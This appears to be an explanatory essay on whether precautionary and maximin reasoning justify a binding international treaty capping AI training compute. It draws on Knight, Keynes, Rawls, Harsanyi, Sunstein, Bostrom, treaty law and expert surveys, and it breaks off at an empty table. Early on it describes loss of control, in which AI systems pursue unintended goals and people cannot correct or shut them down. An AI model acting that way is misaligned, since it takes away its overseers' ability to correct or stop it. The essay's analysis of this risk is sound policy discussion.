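# When worst-case reasoning justifies binding international commitments on AI

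## Precaution, deep uncertainty and binding commitments

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason, or not a sufficient one, to delay preventing it. The philosopher Daniel Steel writes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that it has been a fixture of international environmental agreements since the 1980s, on subjects from chlorofluorocarbons to climate change, and that it is notoriously hard to define. Some people now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, arguing that states should adopt a binding treaty to limit the most advanced AI because the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is. Opponents reply that such a treaty would be premature, unenforceable or dangerous in itself.

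Suppose a government receives a draft treaty in which each party promises to stop anyone on its territory from training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of total computation. Most proposed treaties would cap this quantity, known as training compute. The cap would affect frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government's advisers agree that more capable models could cause a disaster, and they agree roughly on what it would look like, but not on how likely it is. One says one in a thousand, another says one in five, and a third declines to give a number because she sees no basis for one. Developers will train the next models long before the advisers agree. Joining the treaty would mean giving up some economic growth, some medical research and perhaps a military advantage.

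Three kinds of disaster are at issue. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. The second is misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to kill on a mass scale, for instance with an engineered disease. The third is a great-power war that AI provokes or worsens. The most extreme versions of these disasters end in human extinction.

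### What it means not to know the odds

The terms usually used to describe the advisers' disagreement come from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

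Knight also thought the distinction matters less to a single decision than one might expect. A person facing an isolated case makes a rough estimate and acts on it, whether or not it is based on statistics. But people seldom treat a gamble as isolated, because they expect others of similar size over a lifetime. He made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. An AI catastrophe would be such a case for everyone at once, with no later chance to recover the loss.

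John Maynard Keynes reached a related conclusion in the same year by asking what a probability is. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he argued that some probabilities have no numerical value. His example was the *Waratah*, a ship that vanished in South African waters. Underwriters quoted rates on her of 75, then 83, then 78 per cent as time passed and rumours of wreckage came in, and Keynes doubted that anyone had reasoned his way to those figures. He thought that people sometimes cannot even rank two probabilities. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no fact about whether rain is more likely than not, and a walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

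Keynes's best-known statement of the point came later, in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), which listed the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention as matters on which no scientific basis for a calculation exists: "We simply do not know." (Writers sometimes date this passage to 1921.) He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had made the calculation. The European war began two years later, which shows that an event with no reliable probability is not necessarily improbable.

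Deep uncertainty is the current term for situations where people can name the possible outcomes but cannot give reliable probabilities for them. Weisbach (2015), in *Legal Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, treats "Knightian uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as other names for the same thing, and shows that regulators face it in ordinary work. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency must set a limit for arsenic in drinking water without knowing what low doses do. Ignorance is a worse condition, in which people cannot even list all the possible outcomes. The European Environment Agency has called it "the source of inevitable surprises". A government worried about AI faces some ignorance too, since the eventual harm may be one that none of its advisers has thought of.

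The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a middle ground between risk and deep uncertainty that he calls bounded uncertainty. People know only that a probability lies within some range, say between 1 and 10 per cent. That can be enough to make a decision. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of a treaty, and assume for simplicity that the treaty would remove the danger completely. Expected value, the average of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities, then favours the treaty if C is less than 0.01 × L and counts against it if C is more than 0.1 × L. The government needs a better estimate only if the cost falls between those two figures.

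Sunstein calls this kind of reasoning break-even analysis. He acknowledges that there is no break-even point when a technology's harms could range from nothing to human extinction, its benefits could range from nothing to trillions of dollars, and no one can assign probabilities to either. The minister's advisers are close to that position. The two numbers they gave differ by a factor of two hundred, and the adviser who gave no number may be the most candid.

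Sunstein describes a standard view in economics that denies deep uncertainty exists, because people can always assign a probability, even if only a subjective one. He answers with the philosopher Jon Elster's example: a political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on the number. Some AI dangers seem easier to assign probabilities to than others. Estimates for great-power wars and attempts at mass killing can start from past cases, however limited that evidence is. There is no record of societies that built superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks) and then kept or lost control of it. Knight's description of a case too unique to group with others therefore fits loss of control much better than it fits war or mass killing.

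### What the precautionary principle asks for

Governments gave the precautionary principle its most-quoted wording at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

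Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration requires less than it seems to. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a person who takes no precautions at all still conforms to the Rio wording, so long as they do not cite scientific uncertainty as the excuse. A government could therefore refuse the draft AI treaty on the ground that the treaty would slow growth or help a rival without violating Principle 15, even if the principle extended beyond the environment.

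A stronger version came out of a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a statement. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The participants also shifted the burden of proof to "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". For AI, that would mean a developer has to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it, whereas in most fields today, regulators by default have to show that a product is dangerous.

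The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says that proponents who bear the burden of proof have to prove safety only up to some threshold. It calls the common criticism that they must prove absolute safety, which no developer could do, a misconception. The hard question is where to set the threshold. Shifting the burden also gives companies a reason to test their products, since they must show safety before they can sell. A company that may sell a product until someone else proves it harmful has a reason not to look too closely.

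People who invoke the principle may also have quite different sorts of rule in mind:

- A decision rule picks an option. The usual candidate is maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applied to the draft treaty, a decision rule says join or do not join.
- A procedural rule governs how people reach the decision, for example by settling who must prove what, or which arguments count. Read this way, Rio's Principle 15 just strikes one argument for inaction off the list.
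- A rule about evidence governs what people should accept as true for the purpose of regulating. Toxicologists follow one when they take the dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a reference dose for humans. An AI regulator might likewise treat an ambiguous result on a test for dangerous abilities as a positive one.

A government can adopt the procedural or evidential kind of precaution without committing to any particular limit on AI. Someone who uses "precaution" to argue for a cap on training compute needs a decision rule and has to defend that rule.

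The philosopher Neil Manson found a structure common to the many versions of the precautionary principle, which Turner and Hartzell describe and apply. Every version has three parts. The damage condition specifies the harm, the knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy specifies what to do. If an activity meets the damage condition and the evidence meets the knowledge condition, the remedy follows. Specifying the parts differently produces very different principles.

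| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent carries the burden of proof |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Whatever precaution is proposed |
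| Case for an early AI treaty | Catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation | Credible threat, no reliable probability | Binding international limits, now |

The catastrophe principle is a warning against treating the bare possibility of catastrophe as enough to justify a precaution. Manson objected that the precaution itself could always end in catastrophe, so the rule would require people both to take it and to avoid it. But Turner and Hartzell observe that a demanding enough knowledge condition makes the principle useless in exactly the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. Anyone arguing for an AI treaty therefore needs a standard stricter than bare possibility but loose enough to apply in uncertain cases.

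The remedy that a precautionary principle prescribes deserves as much attention as its other parts but tends to get less. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm while the activity continues, and repairing the damage afterwards. For AI, these might be, respectively, a halt to training, mandatory safety testing, defences against engineered diseases, and a compensation fund. Repair is impossible after extinction, but the other three remedies remain available, and only some forms of them require a treaty.

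### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes a treaty as a written agreement between states or international organisations, governed by international law, through which the parties intend to create legal rights and duties. An agreement's title has little bearing on whether it is binding, and states have called binding agreements conventions, protocols, charters and accords.

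Negotiators first settle the text and adopt it. Adoption fixes the wording but does not oblige any state to carry it out. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) states that a treaty "does not enter into force when it is adopted". Governments then sign. For most major treaties, a signature signals an intention to join, and in the meantime the state must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. The state takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms*.

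Even then, the treaty may not take effect immediately, because it enters into force on its own terms, typically once a set number of states have ratified it. When it is in force, it binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 27, they cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. A party can withdraw as the treaty allows, commonly after a period of notice, or with the consent of all the other parties.

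The process can be slow. The Vienna Convention, a fairly technical text about treaties, was adopted in 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. AI developers release new generations of models within months, so an AI treaty on that timetable would take effect far too late for the systems its drafters had in mind.

A declaration skips most of these steps and usually creates no legal duty. The Treaty Collection gives the Rio Declaration as its example of a text that countries called a declaration because they wanted to state aspirations without binding themselves. But some texts called declarations are binding, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, a treaty between Britain and China. Declarations and treaties can also contain similar wording. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is very similar to a statement in the UN climate convention, which is a treaty. For AI, the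 important distinction is between a binding commitment, which is an obligation under a treaty in force, and a non-binding declaration, pledge or voluntary accord.

"Binding" means something weaker between states than within one. A company that breaks a domestic law faces courts and police that it cannot opt out of. States have never set up a body with both the authority and the force to coerce the strongest among them. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and only some have done so by a standing declaration. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto them. If either broke an AI treaty, the other parties could do little more than protest, retaliate or leave.

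### Three separate questions

The case for binding AI limits now rests on three claims, and people often argue for one as if doing so proved the other two.

Whether precaution is warranted depends on how credible the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and the precaution's downsides, including any dangers it creates. Someone can be deeply unsure about the odds and still conclude that precaution is warranted.

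Sunstein notes that ignorance can turn into uncertainty over time, and uncertainty into risk, which is a reason to delay a binding commitment. US federal guidance on regulation, in effect until 2023, told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but also warned that delay has costs. Waiting makes little sense if the harm would occur before enough was learned and could not be undone.

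A government can take precautions without a binding international agreement. It could license its own laboratories, make developers liable for damage, pay for safety research or join a voluntary accord. A treaty is worth the extra effort and delay mainly where one country's restraint achieves little unless others do the same, and where legal obligation makes them more likely to do so. The size of the worst case does much to determine whether to take precautions at all, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a government's rivals would keep their word.

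## The maximin rule and the conditions that make it rational

Maximin needs no probabilities, so people turn to it when they cannot agree on any, as the government's advisers cannot. Let u(a, s) be the value of the outcome if a government takes option a and the world is in state s. Each option has a lowest value of u across all the states, and maximin picks the option for which that value is highest.

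The table below reduces the draft treaty to two options and two states of the world. The numbers are illustrative. They stand for overall welfare rather than money, and higher is better.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 40 | 30 |
| No limit | 100 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome of limiting AI is 30 and the worst outcome of not limiting it is −1,000, so maximin picks "limit", whether the chance that AI is dangerous is one in two or one in a billion. The choice would be the same if the payoff of 100 were a million, or if the −1,000 were 29, because the rule uses only the ranking of the outcomes and not the distances between them.

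The advisers' disagreement about the chance of disaster makes no difference under maximin, but it does under expected value. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, limiting it is worth 40 − 10p on average and not limiting it is worth 100 − 1,100p. The two are equal when p is about 5.5 per cent. The adviser who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand should therefore oppose the treaty (98.9 without limits, roughly 40 with them), and the one who said one in five should support it (−120 without limits, 38 with them).

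### Harsanyi's objection

Ignoring probabilities can lead to silly decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires catching a plane. The worst outcome of taking the New York job is being stuck with a poor job, while the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires the New Yorker to turn down Chicago, however safe the flight and however good the job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

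Harsanyi thought maximin's basic fault was that it violates continuity. As a bad outcome becomes less likely, it should matter less to the decision, and at some point a sensible person stops worrying about it. Under maximin, the outcome matters just as much when its probability is one in a billion as when it is one in two.

His example assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying by staying at home. Without this assumption, both jobs could end in death and maximin would give no reason to prefer either. The worked choice similarly assumes that limiting AI cannot itself lead to catastrophe, which some opponents of AI treaties dispute.

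### Rawls's three conditions

Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it, and argued that they would choose as if guarding against the worst place. But Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice* (a revised edition of the 1971 book), agreed that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He thought it plausible only in situations with three features, which he took from the economist William Fellner:

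- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
- The person choosing cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the person can hardly accept.

Rawls said the case for maximin is clearest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Two of them do not hold in Harsanyi's example of the New Yorker. Accident statistics give the probability of a plane crash, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about having a better job. The example is a good argument against using maximin everywhere, but Rawls did not propose using it that way.

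But Harsanyi also argued more generally that maximin gives reasonable answers only when it does about as well as maximising expected utility. When the two rules differ sharply, he thought expected utility always gives the sensible answer. In the worked choice, the rules agree when p is above 5.5 per cent and disagree when it is below, in which case Harsanyi would tell the government not to limit AI. That is good advice for a government that knows p is below 5.5 per cent, but it does not help one that has no idea what p is, unless one also accepts Harsanyi's view that a rational person always has some probability to work with.

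Sunstein makes a similar reply to economists who say that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. He argues that their objection presupposes probabilities, which people don't have under deep uncertainty. He accepts that the objection can succeed where uncertainty is bounded. If regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, an unqualified maximin rule could still require them to eliminate that risk at great cost. The advisers' estimates for AI span a much wider range, which includes the break-even point.

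Rawls also thought people should be especially sceptical of probability calculations when a decision is fundamental and they have to justify it to others. This seems right for AI. A minister could accept a private gamble on a hunch, but an adviser's guess that the risk is one in a thousand is a poor justification to give people whose lives are at stake. A guess that the risk is high would be an equally poor justification for a burdensome treaty.

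The size of a decision does not by itself justify using maximin. Rawls defended the rule against Harsanyi by calling it "a macro not a micro principle", meaning roughly that maximin is for big decisions and expected value is for small ones. Harsanyi answered that he could easily rewrite his examples for several hundred thousand people, and asked what number of people would mark the boundary. An advocate of an AI treaty therefore has to show that Rawls's conditions hold.

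### From justice to precaution

In *A core precautionary principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) turned Rawls's conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. Gardiner introduces it with an example that Sunstein quotes. With option A, you receive $100 or get shot. With option B, you receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose B, because its worst outcome is better than getting shot. If you knew that A was almost certain to pay out and B almost certain to end in the slap, A might be the better choice. But if you know nothing about the odds, it seems reckless to risk getting shot for an extra $50.

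Under Gardiner's principle, people should take precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold. He also requires the threats to be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives buying insurance as an everyday example. He thinks the principle also fits climate change, because the world economy could manage the costs of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, arguing that actually eliminating the worst case for the climate would mean far higher energy prices, and therefore more unemployment and poverty.

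Gardiner also applied the principle to genetically modified crops. Sunstein remarks that this example now looks badly out of date, as does the philosopher Jon Elster's use of maximin against nuclear power in 1983. The examples are a reason to be less confident that a new technology meets the rule's conditions, though they do not show that the rule is wrong.

The philosopher Mariam Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any single rule could do what Gardiner wants. She takes her examples from navigation, where precaution consists of several practices, each suited to a different stage between first meeting a problem and resolving it. Nobody can rank these practices as stronger or weaker versions of one principle. If she is right, an AI treaty that fails Gardiner's test might still be sensible on other precautionary grounds. But a government has to accept or reject the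 treaty, so it needs a way to make that decision, even if precaution also includes many other practices.

### When Sunstein would use maximin

Sunstein has become more cautious about maximin. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he called maximin "an appealing decision rule whenever uncertainty is present" and proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In *Maximin* (2020), he called it generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being.

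He made an exception for four situations. In the first, the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In the second, they are highly improbable but so bad that preventing them is worthwhile on expected value anyway. In the third, the probabilities have a fat tail, so extreme outcomes remain likely enough to dominate the average. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities can't be assigned to the outcomes. When the worst case is likely enough or bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends eliminating it, and maximin is a quicker way to the same answer. Under Knightian uncertainty, expected value can't be calculated, so the case for maximin has to rest on other grounds.

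Even under those conditions, Sunstein warns in a 2024 article, maximin creates serious problems if eliminating the worst case would impose high costs and risks, destroy very large benefits, or create new dangers that are themselves uncertain. To illustrate the problem of cost, he imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards that it knows are likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend so much on one catastrophe that it has nothing left for a hazard with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. Other things besides AI might end civilisation, so a government that applied maximin only to AI would have to explain why.

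He calls the very large benefits "miracles" and describes them as a possible mirror image of worst cases. A technology might have a small or unknown chance of an extraordinarily good result, and maximin gives that chance no weight.

Rawls's conditions may also make the maximin rule trivial. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, it obviously should, with or without the rule. If it must give up a lot, people presumably care about the loss, so the condition that they care little about gains above the worst case fails. Sunstein avoids this problem by treating the condition as a matter of degree. He asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Governments can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

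In one of his examples, one option pays 10 at best and −5 at worst, and the other pays 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin favours the safer option, but whether that is sensible depends on whether the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial or a matter of life and death. The case for maximin is much stronger in the worked choice, where limiting AI improves the worst outcome by 1,030 and gives up 60 in the good one. But that is only because of the numbers in the table, and people who disagree about AI treaties largely disagree about whether 60 is close to right.

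Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would also forfeit "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He also doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. But he ends by naming AI among the problems for which strong protective measures are reasonable, if the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. These remarks are consistent as long as strong measures don't have to eliminate the worst case no matter what gains are lost.

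The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, is less hesitant and calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to a maximin strategy. He cites the uncertainty of AI's future path and the substantial risk of catastrophe that many AI experts see. He says much less about AI's benefits, though he concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judge that the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms. His brief treatment of benefits would matter more for a worldwide cap on training compute than it does for the measure he had in mind, SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers.

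### Would people care little for what they gave up?

Even if nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe and nobody can accept extinction, maximin is reasonable only if the gains above the guaranteed minimum matter very little, which seems false for AI.

Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest as a developer of frontier models, expects artificial general intelligence to raise living standards across the world, deepen scientific knowledge and lower barriers to innovation. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that never building such a system would prevent all of its harms, but calls this problematic because it would give up "massive benefits". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that a state risks human extinction if it wrongly refuses to sign a treaty against superintelligence,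 and risks forgoing economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits if it wrongly halts development.

The larger those benefits are, the worse maximin looks. Suppose that unlimited AI would be worth 10,000 if benign instead of 100. Maximin still picks "limit", but expected value now favours it only if the chance of disaster is above about 91 per cent. Rawls discussed a general form of this problem, in which one option pays either 0 or n, the other pays either 1/n or 1, and n can be any whole number. Maximin always picks the second option. When n is a million, that means giving up a chance at a million to be sure of at least a millionth. Rawls replied that such extreme choices do not arise in designing a just society, because its institutions keep the possible gains and losses within bounds. That reply is not available for AI, because the people who hope for the most from superintelligence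 believe that gains on the scale of a very large n are a real possibility.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Everyone alive today will die, and superintelligence might let them live much longer. In a simplified calculation, if a person expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 400 years if it goes well, attempting it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of immediate death is below 90 per cent. Bostrom's own models add safety progress, discounting of the future and diminishing returns to extra years of life, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

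If Bostrom is right, it makes no sense to say that people care little for anything above the guaranteed minimum. But his conclusion depends heavily on whose interests he counts. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he notes that he set aside an impersonal analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that other important factors bear on which timeline would be best. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and a calculation confined to existing people leaves that out.

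Not all existing people want the operation either. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, writing at 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Unlike a patient who chooses risky surgery for himself, a government or company that builds superintelligence takes the risk for everyone, including people who would rather have had their 40 years.

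Considering how much extra wealth is worth leads to nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that a planner with a realistic degree of risk aversion would probably avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was "almost" completely safe. A standard formula that helps explain why sets today's consumption at 1 and values any level of consumption c at −1/c plus a constant. Doubling consumption then adds 0.5, multiplying it by ten adds 0.9, and no amount of growth can add more than 1, so growth can justify only a limited chance of losing everything.

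This is close to a mathematical version of Rawls's condition, since someone with these preferences cares little whether they become ten times or a thousand times richer. However, the results are extremely sensitive to the level of risk aversion, and they concern growth in consumption, whereas Bostrom's patient wants more life. For people who are already comfortable, the condition about gains is plausible if AI mainly offers more wealth, but much less plausible if it offers a cure for ageing.

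### How much a limit would really cost

Defenders of a treaty can say that it would only delay most of the gains. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has called for a moratorium until there is broad scientific consensus and public buy-in, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. If such a moratorium works as intended, the 40 in the table is too low. Suppose a delayed 100 is worth 85. The treaty then lowers the payoff by 15 in the good case, and it has the higher expected value whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1.4 per cent.

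Someone who dies during the delay, though, never receives the postponed cure. That is why Bostrom wants any pause to be brief and to come late. The abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) recommends, for many settings of his models, developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment. A cap on training compute would impose the delay much earlier. The cap could also last far longer than intended if the parties never agreed that the conditions for lifting it had been met.

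A treaty could also leave most AI unrestricted. Developers could still build narrow systems, such as those that predict protein structure, and people could still use general models below the cap. How much of AI's benefit this preserves depends on how the treaty is drafted and on whether the medical and scientific advances people hope for need more capable general models, which nobody knows. The treaty considered in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* would ban activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and a cautious regulator could read that to cover much ordinary research.

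Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies would reduce AI risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. Such policies would easily satisfy Rawls's condition, but they are also the easiest to justify without maximin. Opponents may deny that a given policy would affect innovation so little. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce as saying that even SB 1047 would "inevitably" discourage innovation.

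Finally, a defender can admit that the lost gains are large but argue that the guaranteed minimum is good enough. Rawls's argument relied on a "satisfactory minimum" that people would not want to jeopardise for more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets caring little for gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that interpretation, people can care a great deal about curing cancer and still refuse to risk humanity's survival for it.

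Whether the minimum is satisfactory depends on who has to live with it. A healthy person in a rich country might happily keep the world as it is, but someone with a fatal disease or in extreme poverty has much less reason to. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which most people, when choosing how to distribute goods, insisted on a guaranteed minimum for everyone and then maximised the average above it, so they still cared about gains once the minimum was secure.

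The treaty must also be able to guarantee the minimum. Rawls wrote of what the chooser "can, in fact, be sure of" by following maximin. If a rival secretly trains a dangerous model, a state that complied with the treaty does not get 30 and may suffer the same −1,000 as everyone else, having already given up its share of the benefits.

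## How credible an AI catastrophe has to be

Under maximin, the choice of which states of the world to consider largely determines the answer. The worked example includes a state in which AI is dangerous. A critic could add an implausible state in which limits on AI provoke hostile aliens, with a payoff of −2,000, and maximin would then reject the treaty.

Gardiner tries to exclude such inventions by requiring that threats be realistic in "some appropriate sense", but he doesn't specify that sense. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with his condition that nobody has reliable probabilities, since calling a threat realistic seems to require some idea of how probable it is. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster answers that the probabilities in such cases are unclear rather than absent. Anyone with some evidence for an outcome can estimate a rough range for its probability, even if the range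 is too wide for a cost-benefit calculation.

### Mechanisms and thresholds

The philosopher Henry Shue tried to define a credible threat without putting a number on its probability. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), he argues that people must act promptly when the possible losses are massive, the likelihood passes a threshold and the costs of prevention are not excessive. A threat passes the threshold if people understand the mechanism behind it well and can see the conditions for that mechanism accumulating. Shue calls this his "anti-paranoia requirement". All the oxygen on Earth bursting into flame, an example from his *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, fails the requirement because nobody knows of any way it could happen. Climate change passes because scientists have understood the greenhouse effect for more than a century and the gases are building up.

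Shue wanted to avoid alarmism, but his test can miss real dangers. In the earlier essay, he did not think the conditions for the most extreme climate outcomes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, were accumulating yet, so his test excluded them. Research published in 2014 then found that the ice sheet's collapse was already under way and could not be stopped.

Regulators more often use a numerical cut-off. Under the de minimis principle, they ignore risks below some very low probability. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced it in the 1980s because many substances can cause cancer in principle, but some are extremely unlikely to do so in the quantities people consume. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, mention food additives with a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. Most philosophers who defend precaution think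 it needs such a cut-off, but Carter and Peterson find a problem with each simple way of setting one.

One problem is whether the standard of evidence should fall as the stakes rise. If it stays fixed, a defender of precaution cannot explain why a possible catastrophe justifies action on weaker evidence than a possible nuisance does. If it falls, someone has to judge how high the stakes are, and people disagree about that. An environmental agency would consider the extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon a grave loss, but a construction company that wants to build there would not. The standard would be far too low if the most alarmed party set it, and about the same in every case if everyone's views were averaged. This disagreement seems a smaller problem for human extinction, since hardly anyone disputes how bad that would be.

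The other problem is that the estimate itself may be wrong. Suppose someone puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate is right. Multiplying the two gives 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹. This is absurd, because it makes the substance look safer as trust in the estimate falls.

Carter and Peterson also consider separate thresholds for probability and confidence. Suppose a regulator ignores a risk only if its estimated probability is below one in a million and confidence in the estimate is at least 95 per cent. It would then ignore a risk of just under one in a million held with 95.1 per cent confidence, but would have to act on a risk of one in a trillion held with 94.9 per cent confidence.

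The multiplication is wrong because it leaves out the 99 per cent chance that the estimate is mistaken. If q is the chance that the estimate is right, p₁ the probability it gives, and p₂ the probability of harm if it is wrong, the overall probability is q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂. If p₂ is one in a thousand, the substance has about a one in a thousand chance of causing cancer, roughly a million times the original estimate. This formula corrects the arithmetic, but it requires a value for p₂, which nobody can estimate reliably under deep uncertainty.

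Hopster thinks multiplication is fine as long as people hold the outcome fixed at the worst realistic case. If the evidence that the North Sea could rise by two metres this century turns out to be weak, for example, a two-metre rise becomes less credible. In his view, a threat must also pass the filter before the standard of evidence may fall as the stakes rise, so a fear that 5G networks cause disease does not become credible just because the disease would be terrible.

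Hopster seems to have a different estimate in mind from Carter and Peterson. A danger is less credible when the evidence for it is weak, and more credible when the evidence of safety is weak. For AI, both kinds of evidence are weak.

### What experts expect

Advocates of a treaty often start with expert opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a survey of AI researchers and remarks by company leaders as evidence of a significant threat. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

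In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was not published in a journal until October 2025. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was much higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very large numbers.

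The survey's median is just below the break-even point of about 5.5 per cent in the worked example, and its mean is far above it, so even someone who trusted the survey completely would not know what to do.

There are reasons not to trust the survey completely. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The wording of a question also greatly affected some answers. Respondents as a group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience gave a median of about 50 per cent to a similar question about extinction, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

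The newest forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute regularly questions a panel that began with more than 300 AI experts, 60 "superforecasters" with proven records and 1,400 members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

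| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
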